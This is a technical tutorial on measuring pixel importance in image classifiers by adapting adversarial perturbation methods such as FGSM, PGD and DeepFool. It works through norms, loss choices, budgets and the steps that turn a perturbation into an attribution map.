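# Measuring pixel importance in image classifiers with gradient-based perturbations

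## Pixel importance, gradients and bounded perturbations

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave one such network, ResNet50, a photograph of several sheep, and its output included "cow". They made a heat map to show which pixels that prediction depended on, and its hot area lay on the one black sheep. They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

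An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to one output of the classifier, and it can be displayed as a heat map. Gradient-based perturbation, one of many methods for computing these maps, borrows from adversarial attacks. An optimizer searches for a small change to the image that moves the classifier's output as far as possible, and the analyst then examines where the image changed or how large the change had to be.

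### Scores, gradients and norms

Let x stand for the image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, makes a list of 150,528 numbers. For every class c the network computes a raw score, the logit z_c(x), and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The predicted class y is the one with the highest logit. Its lead over the runner-up is the margin:

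M(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), with the maximum taken over all classes j other than y.

The prediction changes when M falls below zero. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, make their maps by lowering a margin of this form. Other work uses the logit of a single class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits to probabilities because an optimizer can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The margin deliberately includes the strongest rival's score, so it helps explain why the classifier chose sheep over cow, which is slightly different from explaining why it chose sheep at all.

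The input gradient g is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every number in x. Each entry g_i is the rate at which the output changes as x_i changes and the other values stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 entries.

A perturbation δ is a list of changes to add to x, and a norm measures its size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. Moving 100 pixel values by 0.01 each gives an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Moving one value by 0.1 gives 0.1 on all three. The two perturbations are the same size under L2, but the first is ten times larger under L1 and ten times smaller under L-infinity. The choice of norm therefore determines whether an optimizer tends to spread a change over many values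 or concentrate it in a few.

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation norm the analyst allows. An adversarial perturbation is a small δ, found by optimization, that lowers the margin or changes the predicted class. Some papers, such as *DeepFool* (2015), reserve the term for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The norm of this smallest perturbation is called the minimum perturbation norm.

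### Four meanings of importance

These definitions do not settle what a high score in an attribution map should mean. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as inputs but only one prediction to fit them to, so infinitely many maps are possible. At least four notions of importance are in use.

- **Sensitivity:** a small change to this pixel alters the output.
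- **Contribution:** this pixel accounts for some share of the score, relative to a baseline, which is a reference image (often plain black) that stands for the absence of information.
- **Necessity:** without this region the prediction fails.
- **Sufficiency:** this region alone preserves the prediction.

Gradients and bounded perturbations can both miss a variable's contribution, even in very simple cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the variable has contributed the entire output relative to a baseline of 0, but the gradient is zero. A perturbation also leaves the output unchanged unless its budget exceeds 1, the distance back to the slope.

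A prediction can also be sensitive to pixels that contribute nothing to it. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, show a handwritten 2, white on black, in which turning certain background pixels white would change the digit into a 0, an 8 or a 9. The prediction is sensitive to those pixels, but they contribute nothing when measured against a black baseline because they are already black.

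Part of an image can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. If a photograph shows two white sheep and either would be enough for the label "sheep", neither is necessary, because the classifier would still predict "sheep" with one of them covered.

An attack directly measures sensitivity over a small neighbourhood of the image rather than at a single point. Inferring any of the other three from sensitivity requires a further assumption.

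Measuring contribution this way assumes that the output is roughly linear between the baseline and the image. Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, argue that the features that do most to change a classification under a minimal perturbation must also have contributed most to it. This argument holds well enough for a linear model with features on comparable scales, but the flat function above is a counterexample to the general claim.

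Hsieh and colleagues explicitly base their treatment of necessity and sufficiency on two assumptions. If a region is important, small changes confined to it should easily overturn the prediction, and if the region is frozen, changes to everything else should have a weaker effect. They relate this to removing pixels by arguing that an adversarial perturbation is the worst case, so a prediction that withstands it should withstand other alterations too. But this guarantee covers only alterations within the same norm bound, and painting half an image black is usually a far larger change than any attack makes. Also, in an image of a sheep, a perturbation confined to the animal may overturn the prediction "sheep" by adding faint evidence for "cow", without erasing anything that made the animal look like a sheep. This would show that the prediction is sensitive to changes in the region but leave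 open whether the region is necessary.

All of this applies beyond attacks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is surely error, but some must arise because the methods measure different things.

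### From attack to measurement

Attacks on image classifiers began with the discovery that the networks were fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network assign it a label they had chosen. They altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich", though people could hardly see the changes.

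Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect using a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn, which can be large for an image because n is very large. They then derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs and shifts every pixel value by the same amount. With it they made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. They wanted to generate altered images quickly for training, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

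Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and brings the perturbation back inside the budget after each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to train robust models, meaning classifiers whose output changes less under small perturbations. They also ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar values of the loss (the error measure that the attack increases), although the perturbations lay far apart. When PGD is used as a measuring instrument, the strength of the effect therefore seems to be more repeatable than its location.

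Work on explanation had arrived at nearly the same computation from the other side. Simonyan and colleagues published in December 2013, the same month as Szegedy and colleagues. They approximated the class score near the image by a linear function and used the size of each derivative as the pixel's importance. One of their reasons was that a large derivative marks a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. An attacker wants exactly those pixels. For a small perturbation,

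M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + Σ g_i δ_i.

A gradient map displays the sizes of the g_i. An attack chooses the δ_i that make the sum as negative as the budget allows, and under the L2 norm the best choice is proportional to the gradient. Elliott and colleagues therefore describe an L2 attack as a slightly more robust way of estimating the gradient. The two results match if the network is linear between the original and altered images. If the network is nonlinear there, the attack recomputes the gradient along the way, capturing some of the curvature that a single derivative misses.

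Several groups then used adversarial attacks to explain classifiers. Elliott and colleagues observed that a counterfactual explanation of a classifier, meaning the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output, is an adversarial perturbation. They also found that an ordinary attack scatters its changes over the whole image, so they added a penalty to keep the changes on the object. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues trained a second network to output the minimal perturbation directly, mainly for tabular data. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar (2021) changed an attack's objective so that the perturbation contained patterns people could recognize. By then, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) had a section on the link between attacks and interpretation.

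The most literal reuse is *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), which uses an attack that Günther's group had published years earlier, without changing the procedure. The attack finds how the pixels must change to produce a target output. *FAME* takes the absolute size of that change at each pixel, blurs it, and presents the result as a map of which pixels matter most.

### The methods used for comparison

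The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel. The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues gives each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. SmoothGrad averages such gradients over several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which measures each pixel's contribution to the classifier's output. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies each entry by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

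Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation mapping method, works near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. It takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that in a ResNet, a 7 by 7 grid has to cover 224 by 224 pixels, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the map.

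The remaining methods alter the image and watch the output, and most of them need no gradients.

- **Occlusion**, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch after another with a constant colour and records how the output responds. It comes close to a direct test of necessity, one patch at a time.
- **RISE**, the method behind the sheep map, darkens random parts of the image thousands of times over. A pixel's score is the average output over the trials that left it visible.
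- **LIME** switches superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) on and off and fits a linear model to the responses. The weights of that model are the scores.
- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each feature receives its average effect over all the orders in which features could join the input.
- **Optimized masks**, from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), come from a gradient search for the part of the image whose alteration affects the score most. Of all these methods this is the nearest relative of an attack, except that the search decides only where to blur or cover the picture and cannot set pixel values freely.

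Even methods that aim to measure contribution can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call preferring either answer somewhat subjective.

### Deletion, insertion and bounding boxes

Researchers have no true importance map to compare with, so they test maps indirectly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests that are still the most common. The deletion test roughly checks whether the highest-scoring pixels are necessary for the prediction. It removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and records the probability of the class at each step. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels the classifier relies on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve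 is small. The insertion test roughly checks whether those pixels are sufficient. It starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and the area is large. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) defines the insertion score as the average predicted probability over the steps, so it lies between 0 and 1, as does the deletion score.

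A removed pixel has to be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a classifier may classify an oval region pasted onto a blank canvas as a balloon. Scores are comparable only when the replacement is the same. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), the insertion score of one method on the same classifier was 0.57 with a black reference image and 0.63 with a blurred one.

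Bounding-box tests compare the map with a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object. Elliott and colleagues threshold the map, draw a box around the largest connected area that remains, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an IoU of 50/150, or one third. Elliott and colleagues count an object as found when the IoU reaches 0.5. A looser test, the pointing game, checks only whether the map's highest point lies inside the hand-drawn box.

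Overlap with a box measures how well a map agrees with a person's idea of where the object is, not any of the four kinds of importance. If a classifier recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, as Petsiuk and colleagues suggest it might, a map loses points for correctly marking the road.

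## Choosing the norm, the loss and the budget

To measure pixel importance with an attack, an analyst has to choose a norm, a loss (the quantity that the attack raises or lowers) and a budget (the limit on the size of the perturbation). The norm has the largest effect on the resulting map. Under the L-infinity norm, the best single step changes every pixel value by the same amount, so a map of the size of those changes would be uniformly grey.

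### The best small change under each norm

To first order, the best perturbation δ makes Σ g_i δ_i as negative as the budget ε allows, where g is the gradient of the margin. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) lists the solutions for all three norms, and each solution follows from how the norm combines the pixel changes.

The L-infinity norm limits each value separately. Moving value i by ε lowers the margin by at most ε|g_i| and leaves the full allowance for every other value. The best choice is to move all of them by ε, each against the sign of its gradient:

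δ_i = −ε sign(g_i).

This is the FGSM step, with the margin as the loss.

The L1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. A unit of change to value i lowers the margin by |g_i|, so all of ε should go to the value with the largest |g_i|. If several values tie, any division of ε among them works equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

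The L2 norm limits the sum of the squared changes. The first small change to any value adds almost nothing to that sum, but each further bit adds more, at a rate of 2|δ_i|. At the best δ, the ratio |g_i| / 2|δ_i| must be the same for every value. Otherwise, shifting some of the change from one value to another would lower the margin further at the same norm. The changes are therefore proportional to the gradient:

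δ = −ε g / ‖g‖₂,

where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 norm of g.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives a general formula for the best change under an Lp norm, which adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root. The size of the best change to value i is proportional to |g_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This power is 1 only at p = 2, so only the L2 norm makes the changes proportional to the gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the power falls to 0 and all the changes become equal in size. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the value with the largest gradient. Other norms between these extremes preserve the order of the gradient sizes but distort their ratios. Under L4, for example, a value with eight times the gradient gets only twice the change.

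A one-step L-infinity change does not rank pixels, while a one-step L2 change ranks them exactly as the gradient does. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two pixels with gradients of 0.01 and 0.71. The L-infinity step uses only the gradient's sign and moves both pixels equally far, whereas the L2 step moves the second 71 times as far as the first.

An L-infinity attack with many steps can change pixels by unequal amounts, because the sign of a gradient may flip between steps. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) includes an attack on handwritten digits that takes 50 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches that limit after 30 steps and stays there, while a pixel whose gradient alternates in sign ends up near its starting value. The size of each change then mostly depends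 on how consistently the gradient kept its sign, so a pixel with a tiny but steady gradient can get the highest score on the map.

The choice of norm matters less if the map multiplies each change by the gradient, because this restores the differences in gradient size that sign steps remove. Zhu and colleagues score pixels this way and tested both L2-normalized and sign steps. The insertion scores were 0.541 with L2-normalized steps and 0.537 with sign steps on Inception-v3, 0.324 and 0.321 on ResNet-50, and 0.286 and 0.281 on VGG16.

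### A four-pixel example

The same derivation gives a first estimate of how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction. The best step of size ε lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₂ under L2, by ε Σ|g_i| under L-infinity and by ε max|g_i| under L1. Dividing the margin by the factor multiplying ε therefore gives the minimum perturbation norm to first order, a result that *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) states for general Lp norms.

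Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1 on a grey image with four pixels, A to D, and the gradient of the margin is (4, −2, 2, 1). The gradient's L2 norm is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, the sum of its absolute values is 9, and its largest absolute value is 4. The minimum norm of a perturbation that brings the margin to zero is therefore 1/5 = 0.2 under L2, 1/9 under L-infinity and 1/4 = 0.25 under L1. These values are exact because the classifier is linear.

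| Norm minimized | Change to A, B, C, D | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.16, 0.08, −0.08, −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| L-infinity | −0.11, 0.11, −0.11, −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| L1 | −0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each perturbation brings the margin to zero, and each is the smallest of the three under its own norm. Only the L2 row reproduces the gradient's order, with A first, B and C tied, and D last. B changes in the opposite direction from the others because brightening it lowers the margin.

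The L2 row also shows that the size of a change differs from its effect. A changes twice as much as B, and each unit of change to A has twice the effect. A therefore accounts for 0.64 of the fall in the margin, B and C for 0.16 each, and D for 0.04. A's score is twice B's in a map of the changes and four times B's in a map of their effects.

### L2 projected gradient descent, step by step

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD repeats the one-step rule, recomputing the gradient each time. Maini and colleagues give the step and the projection for each norm. The L2 version with the margin as the loss is as follows.

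1. Start with δ = 0, and choose a budget ε and a step length α.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the margin at x + δ.
3. Divide g by its L2 norm, so that its length is 1.
4. Take a step: replace δ with δ − α g/‖g‖₂.
5. Project: if ‖δ‖₂ is larger than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.
6. Clip: set any value of x + δ below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, then recompute δ as the difference from x.
7. Go back to step 2, unless the stopping rule applies. With a fixed budget, stop when the margin no longer falls. In a search for the smallest perturbation, stop when the prediction changes.

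Dividing by the norm in step 3 keeps the step length fixed regardless of the gradient's size. Maini and colleagues note that raw gradients at an unaltered image are typically too small for efficient progress. The projection in step 5 shrinks every change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. An L-infinity projection would instead cap each change separately at ε, making the largest changes equal in size. Clipping cannot push the perturbation over the budget, because it only moves values back towards the original image.

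On the four-pixel image, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first step gives δ = (−0.04, 0.02, −0.02, −0.01) and lowers the margin from 1 to 0.75. The second step lowers it to 0.5 and uses up the budget. A third step would increase the norm of δ to 0.15, and the projection would multiply δ by 2/3, returning it to its value after the second step. In a nonlinear network, the gradient would have changed direction by then, and later steps would move δ along the boundary of the budget to a point with a lower margin.

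There must be enough steps to allow this sliding. Maini and colleagues train with 100 steps of 0.1 for a budget of 2.0 on handwritten digits, and with 50 steps of 0.05 for a budget of 0.5 on the small colour photographs in CIFAR10. In both cases the steps add up to five times the budget. For testing they use more steps, 200 and 500.

They also restart their test attacks from ten random points, which helps an attacker find a stronger perturbation. Starting from zero is better for an importance map. If part of a random start has no effect on the margin, the optimizer has no gradient with which to remove it, so some of it remains in the map and looks like an importance score.

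*FAME*, the explanation method that reuses an older attack unchanged, has no budget or projection, so the number of steps controls how far the image moves. Zhang and Günther divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of its L2 norm and take 500 steps, each of which moves the most sensitive value by 1/255. The changes within a step are still proportional to the gradient. They judged by eye that a map made after one step was very coarse, that maps settled between about 75 and 200 steps, and that steps beyond 300 mainly added activity in the background. These step counts apply to that step length, but the results are a reason to check any map at several stopping points.

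### Logit, margin or cross-entropy

Step 2 can use the gradient of a different loss, which may change the direction of the perturbation. Zhang and Günther lower the logit of the predicted class. This is a reasonable way to find the pixels that support the class score, but it may not change the prediction. For example, if the attack lowers the logits of "sheep" and "cow" together, the prediction may remain "sheep" even after a large fall in the sheep logit.

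The prediction can also change when the logit of the originally predicted class rises. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example in which the outputs for classes A, B and C change from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6), which changes the prediction from C to B. A method that divides up the fall in C's logit then has a negative total to distribute. They use softmax probabilities instead, and the probability of C falls from 35.6% to 33.8%. The margin works equally well here, falling from 0.05 to −0.05.

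Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. For the predicted class y it equals −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of that class, and an attack raises it. Its gradient is

−Σ p_j (∇z_y − ∇z_j), summed over every class j other than y,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image. Raising the cross-entropy therefore lowers the lead over all the rivals at once, with each rival weighted by its probability. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the direction is almost the same as for the margin. But suppose "sheep" has a probability of 0.90, "cow" has 0.02 and the other classes share 0.08. The comparison with "cow" then has only a fifth of the total weight, and the map mostly shows what separates sheep from everything else.

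The weights p_j add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient becomes very short when the classifier is confident. Normalizing it to length 1 cancels this effect, except in extreme cases where rounding errors have already corrupted its direction. After normalization, raising the cross-entropy is equivalent to lowering the probability, because the gradients of the two quantities differ only by the factor −1/p_y, as Zhu and colleagues show.

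The margin is the best default for explaining why the classifier predicted this class rather than its closest rival. However, when two rivals have nearly equal logits, the runner-up can switch from one step to the next, which abruptly changes the direction of the gradient. Cross-entropy avoids this by blending the rivals smoothly. If a classifier can assign several labels to the same image, there may be no rival to compare with, so Elliott and colleagues use the score of the label itself. The classifier no longer assigns the label when that score falls to zero.

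### Any other class, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any other class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a class t chosen by the analyst. The natural loss for a targeted attack is z_y − z_t. Hsieh and colleagues use targeted attacks to explain why a classifier chose one class instead of a particular alternative. This gives a separate map for each alternative, whereas an untargeted attack gives only one. For a handwritten 7, the map against 9 marks the upper left of the digit, where extra white pixels would make the 7 look like a 9. The map against 2 marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn it into a 2.

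The minimum norm of an untargeted attack is the smallest of the minimum norms across all target classes, so choosing a target can raise the norm but not lower it. Zhu and colleagues argue against choosing a target in advance because another class may be closer to the image.

The class with the second-highest logit may also be farther away than another class. Suppose the logit for "cow" is 1 below the logit for "sheep", the predicted class, and the gradient of that gap has an L2 norm of 5. For "goat", the gap is 1.5 and its gradient norm is 10. To first order, the distance to "cow" is 1/5 = 0.2 and the distance to "goat" is 1.5/10 = 0.15. An attack on the margin starts towards "cow" and may miss the smaller perturbation. *DeepFool* avoids this by dividing each class's logit gap by the norm of the gap's gradient and moving towards the class with the smallest ratio.

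Even a map from an untargeted attack depends on the class the attack ends on, so that class is worth recording. For example, a map from an attack that changed the prediction from "sheep" to "goat" may differ from one that changed it to "fence".

### A fixed budget, a minimum norm or a penalty

With a fixed budget, every image gets the same ε and the attack lowers the margin as far as it can. This makes the perturbations comparable in size but not in effect. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes this problem in networks that predict how human brain areas respond to pictures. Under the same small budget, the perturbations looked like meaningless noise on standard networks and were too weak to change the predicted response much on robust ones. When the researchers instead fixed the size of the effect and let the norm vary,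 the robust networks needed much larger perturbations, but the changes became recognizable. For instance, perturbations aimed at a face-selective area made the picture look either more or less like a face.

A search for the minimum norm also fixes the effect, here a change of class. Hsieh and colleagues run PGD inside a budget and adjust the budget by binary search, lowering it when the attack succeeds and raising it when the attack fails. They use the L2 norm, with 100 steps and a step size of 1.0.

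*DeepFool* needs no search over budgets. At each step it treats the classifier as linear, computes the smallest L2 change that would reach the nearest class boundary, and applies it, repeating until the class changes. For a linear two-class classifier with margin M, this change is −M g/‖g‖₂², which gives the L2 row of the table. These steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so *DeepFool* multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across it.

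Neither procedure proves that no smaller perturbation exists, so the result is only an upper bound on the minimum norm, and a weak attack can make that bound very loose. For the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, *DeepFool* found perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.0019 times the norm of the image, while FGSM gave 0.047, about 25 times as much. Part of the gap arises because FGSM used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, so many images received a larger change than they needed.

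The remaining option is to add a penalty on the norm to the loss. Elliott and colleagues start from the objective

(M(x + δ) − T)² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where T is a target margin slightly below zero and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Minimizing this expression is equivalent to bringing the margin as close to T as possible inside some L2 budget, but the analyst chooses λ and does not know in advance which budget it corresponds to. The target stops the attack from lowering the margin forever.

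A badly chosen λ can leave the prediction unchanged. With T = −0.1 in the four-pixel example, λ = 1 gives a final margin of −0.06, which changes the class, but λ = 5 gives +0.08, which does not. The direction of δ is the same in both cases because the classifier is linear, so the maps would look identical after rescaling. Their norms would differ, however, and neither would be the minimum needed to change the class.

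A minimum-norm attack is usually the easiest to interpret for a map of one image, because it adapts the size of the perturbation to the image and has a clear end point. It is also the natural choice for masked attacks, where the norm is the region's score. A fixed budget is more useful for comparing the drop in margin across images or classifiers.

### What an L2 budget means in pixels

An L2 norm is hard to picture because it depends on the number of values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 therefore has a root-mean-square change of 3/388 = 0.0077 per value. That is about 2/255, or two of the 256 levels in each colour channel of an ordinary 8-bit image file.

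The same norm of 3 also allows nine values to go from 0 to 1, enough to turn three pixels from black to white. A real L2 attack falls between these extremes, depending on how concentrated the gradient is.

L2 budgets are not comparable between images of different sizes. Maini and colleagues use a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 values, so it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.3/255. Their budget of 2.0 for handwritten digits corresponds to about 18/255. Anyone reporting an L2 norm should therefore also give the image size and the range of the pixel values.

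The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its norm. In a linear model with n values, a random perturbation typically changes the margin by only about 1/√n as much as the best perturbation of the same L2 norm, or about 1/388 as much for the 224 by 224 image.

### What a larger budget adds to the gradient

When the budget is very small, the L2 attack reproduces the gradient map. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), a single normalized gradient step falls short of the best possible step by an amount of order ε². Halving the budget halves the effect but cuts this shortfall to about a quarter, so at small budgets further steps improve the attack very little.

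In a ReLU network the match can be exact, because the network divides the space of images into regions and is linear inside each one. As long as the perturbation stays inside its starting region, the attack only reproduces the gradient map, up to scale, and needs many more computations to do so.

A larger budget lets the perturbation leave the region around the image where the classifier is linear. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain that this can matter because the gradient at the image is perpendicular to the class boundary that would exist if the local linear rule applied everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and face another way, in which case the gradient points at a boundary that does not exist. As evidence that this often happens, they note that repeated gradient steps generally work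 better than FGSM.

They also used several attacks to find the closest boundary point they could, then compared the gradient there with the gradient at the image. The L2 distance between the two gradients was 8.48 on a standard ImageNet classifier and 0.41 on a classifier trained to resist perturbations of L2 norm 3. Some of that difference may reflect shorter gradients in the robust model, but it fits the idea that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the nearest boundary on ordinary classifiers.

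A larger budget provides more information but makes the measurement less local. The gradients are computed on images that are less and less like the original, and the perturbation may build up features of another class. After the predicted class changes, the attack measures the sensitivity of an image that the classifier no longer classifies as a sheep. Zhu and colleagues stop at the change of class to avoid this bias.

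Two quick checks show whether an attack with a chosen budget adds anything to the gradient g at the original image. The first is the cosine similarity between δ and −g. A value close to 1 means that the attack has reproduced the gradient. The second compares the actual fall in the margin with the linear prediction ε‖g‖₂. On the four-pixel image, a budget of 0.1 should lower the margin by 0.5. If the margin of a real network with the same starting margin and gradient fell by 0.8, the gradient must have grown along the way, and the later steps added information that the first gradient did not contain.

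### Clipping and channel normalization

The rule that L2 changes are proportional to the gradient assumes that every pixel value can change freely, but pixels that are almost black or white have little room to change in one direction. Suppose pixel A in the four-pixel example has a value of 0.1 and the other three have room to change. The best L2 perturbation would lower A by 0.16, but A can fall by only 0.1 before it is clipped at 0. That lowers the margin by 0.4, so the other pixels must lower it by the remaining 0.6. The smallest valid perturbation becomes (−0.10, 0.13, −0.13, −0.07), with a norm of 0.22 instead of 0.20.

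A now scores below B and C, although its gradient is twice as large. If A had been completely black, it would have scored zero. A map of the changes can therefore miss a dark pixel that the attack needed to darken further, or a white pixel that it needed to brighten. Leaving out the clipping restores the order, but the attack then tests the network on images with pixel values outside the valid range. A simple compromise is to keep the clipping and mark the pixels that reached a limit.

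Clipping can stop an L1 attack. If the value with the largest gradient is already at the edge of its range, the attack may select it again at every step and make no progress. Maini and colleagues prevent this by considering only values that can still move in the required direction.

Channel normalization causes a different error. For many ImageNet networks, the software first normalizes pixel values between 0 and 1 by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Hsieh and colleagues use standard deviations of 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If a channel has standard deviation s and the gradient with respect to a pixel value is g, the gradient with respect to the normalized value is s·g. An L2 attack on the normalized image therefore makes changes proportional to s·g. Converting them back to pixel values multiplies them by s again, so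 the final changes are proportional to s²·g instead of g.

For these three colour channels, the effect on the ranking is small, because red gains only about 4.5% in weight relative to green. The effect can be serious when the channels have very different spreads, as they may in satellite or medical images. If two channels have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, one gets nine times the weight of the other for the same gradient.

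The effect on the budget is large even for ordinary photographs. A norm of 3 in normalized units is only about 0.68 in pixel units, so two analysts who both report "L2 norm 3" may have used perturbations that differ more than fourfold in size. The clipping limits also change, to −2.12 and 2.25 for the red channel, so clipping normalized values to the range from 0 to 1 would badly distort the image.

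It is safest to make normalization the first layer of the network and run the whole attack on pixel values between 0 and 1. The analyst should also keep the perturbation in floating point, because saving the altered image as an 8-bit file rounds every value to a multiple of 1/255 and erases any change smaller than half that step.

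## Turning a perturbation into an importance map

An attack returns an altered image. Turning it into an attribution map usually takes five steps:

1. Subtract the original image from the altered one to get the perturbation δ.
2. Take the absolute value or the square of every entry.
3. Combine the three colour channels of each pixel into one score.
4. Blur the scores.
5. Divide them by the largest score, so that the map has a maximum of 1.

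Zhang and Günther follow these steps in *FAME*, taking absolute values in step 2 and converting to greyscale in step 3. Every step discards information, and the choices in steps 2 to 4 can change which pixels score highest.

### What each step discards

Subtraction compares only the start and end of the attack. If a pixel brightens for 20 steps and then darkens for 20, its score is zero, even if both movements lowered the margin. Adding up the effect of each step avoids this.

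Taking the absolute value or square of a pixel's change removes its sign, which shows whether the attack brightened or darkened the pixel. In an image of a white handwritten 7 on black, an attack can lower the margin by darkening part of the stroke or by adding white where a 9 would have a stroke. Both areas appear bright on the importance map, although the first contains evidence for the 7 and the second is empty background. A second map that keeps the signs distinguishes them.

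Squaring the changes exaggerates the differences between scores. In the four-pixel example, the absolute L2 changes to A, B, C and D become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 after division by the largest, while the squares become 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.06. However, under the L2 norm, the squares are proportional to each value's effect on the margin when the perturbation is small. This is because the perturbation δ is then proportional to the gradient g, so δ_i² is proportional to g_i δ_i, the effect of value i. In the example, the squares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 of their total, which are exactly the pixels' shares of the fall in the margin. With a larger perturbation in a nonlinear network, δ and g are no longer proportional, and the squares only approximate the effects.

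Combining the channels hides which colour mattered. The usual greyscale conversion weights red by 0.30, green by 0.59 and blue by 0.11 to match the brightness people perceive, so a change in green counts about five times as much as the same change in blue. There is no reason to expect a classifier's sensitivity to colour to follow these weights. Summing the squared channel changes treats the channels equally, and the pixel scores then add up to the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. Summing absolute values also treats the channels equally but can rank pixels differently. For example, a pixel whose three channels each change by 0.1 scores higher than a pixel with one channel changed by 0.2 when using absolute values (0.3 to 0.2), but lower when using squares (0.03 to 0.04).

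The sign of each channel's change must be removed before the channels are combined. If red rises by 0.10 and green falls by 0.05, the pixel's brightness hardly changes, so a greyscale conversion of the signed changes would give the pixel a score near zero.

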